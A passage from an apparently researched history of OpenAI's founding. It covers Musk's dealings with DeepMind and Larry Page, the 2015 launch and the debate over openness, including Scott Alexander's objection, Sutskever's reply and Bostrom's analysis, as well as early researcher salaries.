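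Another possible reply is that a new laboratory could make the race friendlier. In the table, three teams with half the enmity are safer than two teams with total enmity. A foundation that held its technology for the good of the world might give rivals less reason to fear losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores a similar idea by extending the model to firms that promise to share the winner's gains. Brockman seems to have hoped for a similar effect. In November he told Musk that he wanted to enter the field as "a neutral group" and make the conversation about "humanity winning".

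On the morning of the launch, less than three weeks after Brockman's email, Altman told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be planning to "go to war over this".

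## Musk, Google and the dinner of summer 2015

Musk met Hassabis in about 2012 and soon put money into DeepMind. By the end of 2015 he was paying for a laboratory to compete with it. He had worried for most of that time about what AI might do to people, and by 2015 he also feared what Google, and Larry Page in particular, would do with it.

### How Musk came to invest in DeepMind

In August 2010 Hassabis, then 34, spoke about ways of building AGI at a conference in San Francisco, according to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*. He and his co-founders needed money, and few people were interested in AI. Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, explains how they found an investor, according to a *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm. Shane Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected superhuman machines, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who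 then introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel.

Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for the meeting with Thiel for a year and planned to win his attention by talking about chess. The plan worked, and Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

DeepMind's founders believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, and they did not think they were adding to the danger. Mustafa Suleyman said he saw no contradiction in this, since the goal was to "mitigate the downsides" of the technology, not to stop it. Altman's June 2015 plan relied on much the same belief but put different people in charge.

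About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis met Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised, and arranged a tour of SpaceX. Over lunch in the cafeteria, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that and was left speechless. Musk soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

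So the head of DeepMind was one of the people who first made Musk afraid of AI, two years before *Superintelligence* appeared.

### The sale to Google

In the autumn of 2012 Sutskever, his supervisor Geoffrey Hinton and another student published the work on image recognition that made them famous. Baidu offered the three of them $12 million. Hinton did not know what they were worth, so he held an auction to find out. Metz and colleagues report that DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out. Microsoft dropped out twice. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

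Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. Once large companies were paying this much for researchers, he decided that he had to sell. He and his co-founders set two conditions. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google. (Metz and colleagues give a price of $650 million; Fortune gives $500 million.)

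DeepMind's founders gave up money for safety, which is fairly good evidence that they took it seriously. But the conditions depended on Google's willingness to keep to them.

Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he told Hassabis, according to Fortune's summary of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. He also made a failed bid for the company, according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. Mallaby also writes that Musk boasted to Page about DeepMind. If so, Musk may have helped bring about Google's purchase.

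Musk made a profit on his shares and lost his connection to the company. He had been willing to buy it himself, so at this point he objected to the new owner and not to the research.

### The quarrel with Page

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. In July 2015 Musk celebrated his 44th birthday at a resort in the Napa Valley. After dinner on the first night, he and Page sat by a fire pit and argued about AI while other guests gathered to listen. Page expected that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. Musk said that if that happened, humanity was doomed. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Metz and colleagues, who tell this story, quote Musk as later calling the insult "the last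 straw".

Isaacson describes a very similar quarrel at an earlier birthday party, in 2013. In Fortune's summary of his account, Musk went to Hassabis shortly afterwards to argue against the sale.

The date of the quarrel limits what it could have caused. If it happened in 2013, it came before the sale and might explain why Musk opposed it. But he waited two more years before backing a laboratory, so something else must have prompted that. If it happened in July 2015, it came too late to explain either decision. Altman had proposed the laboratory in May, naming Google as the developer to beat, and Musk had replied "Agree on all" on 24 June.

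Musk nevertheless attributed OpenAI's founding entirely to the quarrel when he testified on 28 April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the court (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He dated the conversation to 2015. If he meant the July party, his emails contradict him. He might have meant an earlier conversation, or remembered the insult correctly but got the year wrong.

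A weaker version of his claim could still be true. The quarrel may have turned a casual agreement into a serious commitment, since agreeing to an email is easy and Musk did not settle on a figure for the money until November.

Musk had given a less dramatic account in 2023. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because he used to stay with Page, talk to him late at night about AI safety, and come away thinking that Page did not take it seriously enough. This account is easier to believe because it does not depend on a single evening, and it has some support from before the launch. Ashlee Vance wrote in his biography of Musk, published in May 2015, that Musk had begun to think Page "may very well be working on the end of mankind", though naively. Vance presumably learned this before the July party.

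The two men probably had this argument several times over several years, and people later remembered it as one scene. They may well have quarrelled at both parties.

Page's side of the argument is known only from accounts by Musk and other guests. Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who attended the 2015 party, so Musk is not the only source for the quarrel, but a remark at a party is weak evidence of a settled view. At a TED event in 2014, Page had said that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called a worthy goal. Someone who didn't care whether people survived would be unlikely to say that, although Page could have valued human survival and also thought that machines might have a claim to the future.

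Musk and Page did not disagree about merging with machines. On the day he testified about Page, Musk described the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-chip company, as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". He seems to have been alarmed by Page's calm about a future in which machines replace people. If a machine's owner had that attitude, solving the control problem would not be enough, because the machine could do exactly what its owner wanted and still replace humanity.

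### The ethics board at SpaceX

Google had accepted DeepMind's demand for an independent board, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported on the plan in the year of the sale. The board did not meet until 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Page attended, about a month after their quarrel in Napa. So did Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who later joined OpenAI's board.

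Hassabis came to see the meeting as a betrayal. Mallaby, quoted in the *Book review*, writes that Hassabis had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they exploited what they learned there "to double-cross him".

Part of this complaint seems justified. Musk had agreed to Altman's plan seven weeks before the meeting, which he attended as the future co-founder of a competitor. He can't have told Hassabis, or Hassabis would have had no reason to feel double-crossed later.

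It is harder to show that Musk used what he heard. The meeting can't have given him the idea for OpenAI, because Altman's emails of May and June had already set out its main elements. But it could have made him more worried about DeepMind's progress, which might have made him hurry.

Hassabis had a second grievance. According to the review, he hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best developers together in a single team, an idea that people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. Bostrom had argued for something similar, because a single team would have nobody to race against. On this view, founding OpenAI was itself harmful, and Mallaby compares it to the serpent's arrival in the Garden of Eden.

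Musk saw the same plan as "one mind to rule the world". He and Hassabis were both partly right. A single team is safer only if it is careful and answers to somebody trustworthy. DeepMind belonged to Google, so whether it seemed the cautious option or the most dangerous project in the world depended on whether you trusted Page.

### The dinner in Menlo Park

OpenAI's founders usually trace the company to a dinner that summer. Brockman dated it to August in a blog post from the company's early years. Metz and colleagues place it at the Rosewood hotel, a few weeks after the July party, which is consistent with August. Neither account gives the day, so it is unclear whether Musk went to the dinner before or after he heard DeepMind's plans at SpaceX.

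Brockman named Musk, Altman, Sutskever and himself as guests, and "a handful of others". Later accounts add Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, a young researcher on neural networks. Amodei had helped to review the applications for Musk's grants, and Christiano had been in San Juan, so at least two guests knew the control problem well. None of the three was among the nine technical founders in December, perhaps because they had doubts or just because they had other jobs, but all joined later.

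Surviving accounts of the evening give few details. According to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge, Brockman testified that the group met in Menlo Park to talk about AGI, that Musk arrived an hour late, and that Brockman got a ride home with Altman. In his blog post, Brockman wrote that everyone had come with ideas but that Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI" for the benefit of humanity. The vision may have looked crisp because Altman had written it down in June and Musk had already agreed to it. For the two of them, the dinner was mainly a chance to recruit people to the project.

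Brockman later recalled that the guests asked whether it was already too late to bring together enough of the best researchers, and that nobody could show it was impossible. There were good reasons to think it was too late. DeepMind had been working for five years and could draw on Google's money and computers. Musk later estimated that it controlled about three-quarters of all AI talent. The guests may have underestimated its lead. In March 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, a feat most researchers had expected to take another ten years.

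But the most valuable part of what Google had bought was its researchers, who could resign. Google had paid $44 million for three researchers because so few others knew what they knew. A laboratory that hired a researcher from Google would strengthen itself and weaken its rival. DeepMind had also shown that a start-up could build a valuable laboratory, having grown in about four years from Thiel's £1.4 million into a company worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

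The case for a new laboratory depended on Google's lead being large enough to be dangerous but small enough for a few good hires to close. A new laboratory would have been pointless if nobody could catch Google, and less necessary if several groups could easily do so, because Google would then have been unlikely to end up with power over others. That the lead fell between these extremes was a reasonable guess in 2015.

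### Why Brockman and Sutskever joined

Brockman was interested in AI long before he became interested in Google. After leaving school he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and was struck by the suggestion that people could build a "child machine" and teach it, instead of writing down all the rules. He then wrote a chatbot that could talk convincingly, but only about the weather. At Harvard he asked to do AI research, but the methods his professors showed him relied on hand-written rules, and he gave up the idea.

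He told this story in 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. A steady stream of news about deep learning after 2012 brought him back, as did the discovery that many of his smartest friends from college were now working on it. He was also thinking about safety, which he describes as "more philosophy at the time", and ran a weekly reading group on it at Stripe. He concluded that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best use of his career.

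When Brockman decided to leave Stripe, its chief executive, Patrick Collison, sent him to Altman for advice, apparently hoping that Altman would persuade him to stay. Collison had read drafts of Altman's essays on machine intelligence, so he might have foreseen that Altman would not. Within three minutes Altman could see that Brockman had made up his mind, and asked what he would do next. Brockman said he was thinking of doing something in AI, and Altman said that he was too.

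Brockman doesn't date this conversation, but his account is compatible with the claim in OpenAI's court filing that he and Altman discussed a laboratory before the May email.

Brockman says he joined out of fear and scientific curiosity, and he doesn't mention wanting to beat Google. He gave this account eleven years later, as OpenAI's president and after a trial in which Musk's lawyers had accused him of greed, so he had reason to emphasise nobler motives. The reading group is the most useful detail, because former colleagues at Stripe could contradict him if he had invented it. His public explanation at the time was similar. The day after the launch, Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company* (2015) quoted OpenAI's mission as making sure that AI "has potential to benefit the world".

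After the dinner, Brockman and Altman began to assemble a team. They still lacked what Brockman called an "AI technical visionary" and wanted Sutskever for the role. Musk and Brockman disagree about who recruited him. Musk told Isaacson that he had done so personally, and in 2026 he again claimed in court to have played the central role. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, and finally told him yes by text message just before the launch. Both accounts could be true, since Musk's name and money may have attracted Sutskever while Brockman did the daily persuading.

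Sutskever's reasons are much less clear. He had gone to the conference in San Juan and signed its letter, so he took the long-term questions seriously, but he could have worked on them at Google. Fortune reported that OpenAI offered him a large signing bonus and a salary of $1.9 million, more than ten times the base salary in Brockman's offer letters. That makes it hard to argue that he joined purely out of principle. But it doesn't show that he joined for the money either, because Google could afford to match almost any offer, and in the 2012 auction he and Hinton had chosen Google while Baidu was still bidding.

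Sutskever's texts to Brockman, which Lopatto and Lawler quote from the trial, show one reason for hesitating. He expected Musk to spend perhaps half a day a week with them, and worried that the work "can become very stressful". He added that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it". Musk had a similar worry about Page, that the person who pays for a laboratory is difficult to refuse.

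Others found the work exciting for its own sake. Brockman has said that the group produced a three-step technical plan at an early meeting in Napa, and that OpenAI followed it for the next decade. In court he also described a trip before the launch when the group was stuck in traffic for an hour and a half and enjoyed the conversation too much to notice.

### Fear of Google: risk argument or rivalry?

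Musk's fear of Google was based partly on the argument that it is too risky for anyone to control AGI alone, and partly on a rivalry with particular people.

Many of Musk's remarks were personal. He objected to control by "Larry". Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and once asked at a dinner whether Hassabis was evil, according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. PC Gamer noted that before DeepMind, Hassabis had run a studio that made a video game called *Evil Genius*. In 2015 Musk suggested naming the new laboratory "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind, which reminded him of the "one ring" in *The Lord of the Rings*, according to emails shown in court and reported in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

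Musk's objection to Page could be both personal and a serious argument about risk. If Page really was relaxed about machines replacing people, he was a worse owner of AGI than most, and Musk had talked to him about it far more than outsiders had. Musk also told Isaacson that the friendship ended because of OpenAI, when Page felt betrayed over Sutskever and refused to see him again. If that is right, the final break resulted from the new laboratory and can't have been a motive for founding it.

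Musk's fear of Google looks genuine and lasting, but he seems to have objected less to a single owner of AI when he would be the owner. He wanted to keep DeepMind out of Google's hands, which fits a general fear of concentrated power, but he also tried to buy it. In 2017 he sought control of OpenAI. Brockman testified that when Musk left in 2018, he said he would build AGI inside Tesla, in secret, and that what mattered most was a counterweight to Google. By then he was willing to give up openness and a non-profit structure, but he still insisted on a competitor to Google.

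The other founders left less evidence of a personal feud. Altman's proposal to share control among five people suggests he thought the argument applied to OpenAI too, at least on paper.

Musk later told Carlson that OpenAI had changed a "unipolar world" into a bipolar one. That is a clear improvement for somebody who fears a single owner of AI, but not for somebody who fears an accident. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, going from one team to two accounts for most of the increase in accident risk.

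## The launch of December 2015 and the dispute over openness

By December 2015 Musk and Altman had spent months privately discussing why somebody should compete with Google. In public they talked less about competing with Google and more about sharing. They announced OpenAI on 11 December. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) pointed out that this was the same week as the largest conference for AI researchers. Six days after the announcement, a blogger who had the same worries as Bostrom argued that sharing could make a catastrophe more likely. By 2 January Sutskever was telling his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

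### Drafting the announcement

In November Brockman told Musk that the wording should appeal mostly to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire. Musk preferred something for the general public, with a link to a longer version for recruits. On the morning of 8 December he sent Altman a four-sentence opening, and Altman sent back his own version an hour later.

In the drafts, Musk wanted to ensure that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated", and Altman wrote that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Neither mentioned any other danger. In the published opening, the founders replaced this warning with a call to distribute AI broadly and evenly, and added the condition "safely".

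The table shows how many sentences touch on each subject. A sentence can count toward more than one subject, and a single word like "safely" is enough for it to count.

| Text | Sentences | Danger | Concentration of power | Good outcomes for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's draft | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Altman's draft | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Published opening | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole announcement | 31 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

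The announcement's longest passage about danger is half a sentence. After praising the possible benefits of human-level AI, the founders warned that it could do equally vast harm to society if people built it badly or used it wrongly. The warning covers accidents and misuse, but it is far milder than Altman's February essay. The announcement does not mention extinction, superintelligence or Google.

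The intended audience probably explains most of this. Many researchers disliked talk of catastrophe, and in January FLI had attracted thousands of signatures with a letter that avoided it. Musk and Altman had already spoken publicly about AI, so the founders were not hiding their views. But someone who read only the announcement would have thought OpenAI was a charity that gave away AI research and saw some chance of the technology going wrong.

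OpenAI's page no longer includes the word "safely", which may have disappeared very early. MIT Technology Review quoted a sentence containing the word from OpenAI's website on 12 December, and the quotation matches the copy Conn posted for FLI. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the same sentence on 17 December without "safely". If he copied accurately, OpenAI had removed its only explicit safety condition within a week of the launch. But he changed another word in the same quotation, so he may have been quoting loosely.

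### The safety rule that never reached the bylaws

In an email on 20 November, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk objected to other parts of the email but not to this one.

The founders did not put the rule in the bylaws. OpenAI attached its certificate of incorporation and bylaws to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's charity regulator. The certificate is dated 8 December 2015, the day Musk and Altman exchanged drafts. It commits the company to benefiting the public and states that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but contains nothing about danger. The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, are eleven pages long and cover elections, quorums, grants and directors' legal costs, but not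 dangerous technology.

The directors could still have stopped a release, because the bylaws put them in charge of everything the company did. But somebody first had to notice the danger and persuade them to step in, whereas Altman's rule would have required researchers to get permission before releasing something dangerous.

Adopting the rule might not have helped for long, though. The directors were the company's only members, and members could amend the bylaws, so the people the rule was supposed to guide could have deleted it. The board also lacked the two outsiders Altman had planned to add. The 2017 form lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, who was also the company's president.

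Some version of the rule may have existed elsewhere. Altman had meant to refer to it in the researchers' employment contracts, and the board could have adopted it by resolution. But either would have been less visible and easier to change than a clause in the founding documents.

The certificate also says that attempts to influence legislation could not make up a "substantial part" of OpenAI's activities. This fits awkwardly with Altman's promise in May to support all regulation aggressively, but American tax law requires the limit of charities, so it doesn't suggest that he had changed his mind. He and Musk remained free to campaign in their own names.

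### Many AIs against one villain

Musk and Altman explained more of their thinking in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy. Brockman also took part, according to Elektor's *OpenAI*. Slate Star Codex quotes the main exchanges.

Musk said that some people favoured many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman did not want "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". When Levy asked whether OpenAI's own systems could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected them to, but that they would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google", a rival the announcement had not mentioned.

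Levy then asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question and said they had debated it "quite a bit". Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the few who are not. He thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. If there were only one very powerful AI, he said, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

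For this to work, the AIs have to be roughly equal in ability, since otherwise the strongest could overpower the rest. Their owners also have to be able to control them, and defence has to be about as easy as attack. Whether it is depends a lot on the weapon. In computer security, thousands of defenders can look for the same flaws as the attackers and fix them. An engineered virus, which Altman had written about in February, is much harder to defend against, because a million well-meaning people with good laboratories might not be able to stop what one person had released.

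Altman also told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, which was more than OpenAI had promised in writing. In the announcement, the founders said only that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents. Altman's private plans of June and November were more cautious still, leaving open what to publish and giving the board a veto. He had apparently never intended to share everything.

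### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, published *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December. It begins with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1920 a group of elites worries that the first nation to get the bomb might rule the world. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it blows up the builder's entire hemisphere. They post instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

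Levy had asked about Dr. Evil, but Alexander thought that if Dr. Evil could actually control the first superintelligence, that would already be better than Alexander expected. He worried more about a Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but does not think about safety and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral's competitor, Dr. Good, is willing to spend years on testing. Dr. Amoral skips the tests, so he wins if they start even. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead longer than the testing takes. If he publishes what they learn, Dr. Amoral can download it and the lead disappears, so the most careless developer determines how fast AI is developed.

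Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that every group with the design has a 1% chance of running it before it is safe, and that the groups decide independently. With *n* groups, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 1% for one group, 63% for a hundred and more than 99% for five hundred. Altman wanted as many people as possible to have AI so that they could restrain one another. But if a single failure is enough to kill everyone, each additional owner increases the danger.

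Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and people could control it. He mainly feared a hard takeoff. He wrote that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but that getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He added that people needed all of history up to the nineteenth century to build a vehicle as fast as a human, and then only four more years to build one twice as fast. These analogies are loose, and someone like Hanson, who doubted that intelligence was a single thing to improve, had no particular reason to accept them.

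A fast takeoff also makes testing less useful. Developers could find that an AI as clever as a cow behaves well, but a superhuman system has many more ways to cause trouble. Alexander thought a lot of careful work at the cow stage might still make safety possible. Dr. Good would not have time for that work if everyone else had the program too.

He then questioned whether research had to be shared to keep one company from becoming too powerful. Microsoft had dominated personal computing without gaining tyrannical power, and Apple and Google had overtaken it. Governments can also break up or regulate a company that becomes too powerful. He argued that a company could overpower the American military only if its AI improved too quickly for the government to react, and in that case the research should not be shared with people who would misuse it. Even Larry Page ruling the world did not seem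 nearly as bad to Alexander as extinction.

His argument fits into one inequality. Let q be the probability that takeoff is fast and control is difficult, C the harm that sharing does in that case, and B the harm that it prevents otherwise. Sharing is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × B > q × C

If q is 10%, B has to be more than a ninth of C. If C is extinction, the monopoly that sharing prevents would have to be more than a ninth as bad as everyone dying. If q is 1%, it would only have to be more than a ninety-ninth as bad. So a supporter of OpenAI could reply that a hard takeoff is very unlikely, or that a monopoly would be terrible.

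The second reply is stronger than Alexander allowed, because a company that used AI to rule permanently could ruin humanity's prospects without killing anyone, and Bostrom counts that as an existential catastrophe. Microsoft's example is little help in judging how bad such rule would be. Musk, at least, seems to have had something like this danger in mind.

Sharing might also fail to prevent a monopoly. Anyone can copy published code, but only a few organisations can afford the computers to run it at the largest scale. Google was one of them in 2015, so publishing everything could have helped the company that the founders most wanted to restrain.

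Alexander was less confident than his parable suggests. He hoped that the founders were smarter than he was and knew something he didn't. People in the field had told him that competition was heating up, and he wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation", a gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead of several Dr. Amorals. He also hoped OpenAI would have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. The planned bylaw would have provided one, but the bylaws that took effect eighteen days later did not include it.

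### The email of 2 January

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email headed "congrats on the falcon 9" with a link to Alexander's essay. The first public copies had the sender's name blacked out. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces a fuller version from *Musk v. Altman*, which lists Demis Hassabis as the sender.

Hassabis congratulated Musk on landing a rocket, then brought up the interviews that Musk and Altman had been giving. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was not a "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem" and that it might increase the risk to the world. He asked Musk for his counter-arguments.

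Hassabis had an interest in the answer, since OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff. But he had warned Musk about superintelligent machines in 2012, before OpenAI existed, so there is little reason to think he invented the concern in response to its launch.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accurately summarised the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes things easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He did not dispute this, and replied that OpenAI should start being less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was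 still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

Five minutes later Musk wrote back, "Yup". The published thread contains no reply to Hassabis.

Sutskever was answering an objection about hard takeoff, but his plan works best if takeoff is slow. OpenAI could then publish for years and stop when it noticed that its systems were becoming dangerous. In a hard takeoff there may be no warning, and a careless competitor may already have most of the science by the time anyone realises it is dangerous.

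The plan also brings back the problem that openness was meant to solve. If OpenAI stopped sharing just before it built AGI, a small group would control the most powerful technology in the world and promise to use it for everyone's benefit. DeepMind's founders could have made the same promise. OpenAI would then differ from DeepMind only in its non-profit status and the character of the people in charge. Anyone who distrusted those people would no longer have Altman's many AIs as a safeguard.

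In its 2024 response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI cited this exchange as evidence that he knew the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. It is good evidence of that, although his one-word reply does not suggest much reflection. The exchange does not show what donors, recruits or the public understood, and three weeks earlier Altman had told Levy that everything would be available to everyone.

The founders kept the idea secret only briefly. In March 2016 a fact checker from *Wired* sent Brockman questions, and he drafted an answer, which Musk approved. Brockman wrote that giving away research was the best approach for now, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits.

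The official wording changed too. In the announcement, the founders had wanted AI itself to be broadly distributed. In the mission statement from OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reproduces, they wanted to help build "safe AI technology" and to distribute "AI's benefits". An organization can distribute the benefits of a technology without sharing the technology itself. The founders still favored openness, since the same statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in full, ends with a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". In the charter it adopted in 2018, OpenAI again promised "broadly distributed benefits".

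### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom took up the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper he circulated in 2016 and published in *Global Policy* in 2017. He distinguished several kinds of openness, including openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term.

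His long-term conclusions were more mixed. Openness about safety techniques and goals still looked beneficial, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that caused delay or limited performance.

This is Alexander's point about Dr. Good's lead, and the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough idea of how much the lead matters. When teams know one another's capabilities and are totally hostile, the winner's level of safety equals its lead. If publishing shrinks that lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of a safe outcome falls from 30% to 10%. Bostrom added, much as he had in his book, that anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want faster development, and therefore openness.

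Sutskever's policy of being open early and closed later is close to Bostrom's conclusion, but their reasons differed. Bostrom argued that openness would benefit society in the short term. In his email to Musk, Sutskever gave only recruitment as a reason. Hiring the best researchers would help OpenAI compete, and Bostrom was worried about competitive pressure.

### Absorbed or replaced?

The founders understood Bostrom's argument about control. Altman had published his own version of it in February, and Sutskever could restate Alexander's objection in a sentence. But when they explained why OpenAI should exist, they mostly talked about power. In April 2016 a reporter asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears of AI "hysterical". Musk recommended caution and said that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", adding,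 "That is why we created OpenAI."

OpenAI's founders made firmer commitments about sharing their work than about when to stop it, roughly the reverse of what you would expect if their main worry had been a machine that nobody could control. They wrote open-sourcing into the certificate of incorporation, with a qualification, and told a journalist that they would share everything, but left the one concrete safety rule out of the bylaws. Concern about accidents remained mainly as a reason to make exceptions to openness later.

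That was less true of Sutskever than of Musk. Three weeks after the launch, when somebody pointed out that openness could be dangerous, Sutskever said he was willing to give it up. Musk agreed at once, but his emails in February 2016 were about how to beat DeepMind.

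## Money and control: what the later record shows

To beat DeepMind, OpenAI had to hire researchers whom much richer companies also wanted. On 21 February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what OpenAI and its competitors were paying and asked for his advice. Musk replied, "Let's go higher." The list is the best evidence of whether the first employees joined for the money. Most of the evidence about the founders' own interest in money and control comes from 2017, when they tried to turn OpenAI into a business, and from the 2026 trial.

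### What the researchers gave up

The figures below come from Brockman, except those about Sutskever. Fortune reported Sutskever's salary at OpenAI, and *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported his testimony about the salary he turned down at Google.

| Researcher | OpenAI, per year | Elsewhere, per year |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $275,000, plus YC stock | $250,000 (DeepMind offer) |
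| Wojciech Zaremba | $275,000, plus YC stock | about $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) |
| Ilya Sutskever | $1.9 million, plus a signing bonus | $6 million (Google) |
| Ian Goodfellow, candidate | $275,000, plus YC stock | $765,000 (Google, mostly stock) |
| Andrew Tulloch, candidate | $175,000, plus a $125,000 bonus | $800,000 (Facebook, much of it stock) |

OpenAI had offered the founding team $175,000 each. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that he thought they were "all motivated by the mission", but that a rise would be a good signal. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to everyone's salary and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

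The founding team also got 0.25% of YC stock. Brockman valued a stake of 0.12% at $125,000. Nobody could sell the stock for eight years, so he had reduced its expected value by 20% for each year of waiting. Its value at the end of that time would be

$125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000

On the same assumptions, 0.25% was worth about $260,000 at the start and $1.55 million after eight years. Even if OpenAI had granted that much every year, Zaremba would have earned less than half of what Facebook had offered him.

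Musk warned recruits in his draft of the announcement that the pay was "low compared to what others will offer". That was true for most of them. Schulman, however, gave up little or nothing, although he thought he could easily get DeepMind to pay $300,000.

Money therefore doesn't explain why Zaremba or Sutskever joined. But accepting lower pay doesn't show that they feared AI. A researcher could take a pay cut for good colleagues and a famous backer. Diederik Kingma, another founder, wrote that the environment would be "really special" and that "Elon's involvement is awesome", in an email quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026).

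### A non-profit with no product

Of the founders, Musk came closest to proposing a business in 2015. On 20 November, in reply to Altman's plan for a non-profit, he wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary American company with shareholders. He said that paying people partly in YC stock and partly in a non-profit salary made their incentives less clear. He did not say who would own the company, and within three weeks he had accepted the non-profit.

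At a conference in June 2015, the month he sent Musk his plan, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was partly joking, and he invested in companies for a living, so the remark shows that he saw a commercial opportunity in AI but not that he meant OpenAI to take it.

The non-profit form is the best evidence against a commercial motive. A non-profit has no shares, so the founders could not sell a stake or collect profits. Altman and Musk do not mention a product, a customer or a price in their 2015 emails. Two years later OpenAI's showpieces, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that was learning to solve a Rubik's cube, were good for impressing researchers but hard to sell.

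Musk also disliked the first large commercial deal Altman brought him. In September 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting its products. Musk replied that this made him "feel nauseous", but he accepted a version without the promotion.

The founders may have chosen a non-profit mainly because it helped with recruiting. In September 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground as they moved towards a for-profit company, according to call notes that OpenAI published. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit to keep it. People can believe in a principle and also notice that it is useful, but these remarks make the non-profit form somewhat weaker evidence of selflessness.

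### The billion dollars

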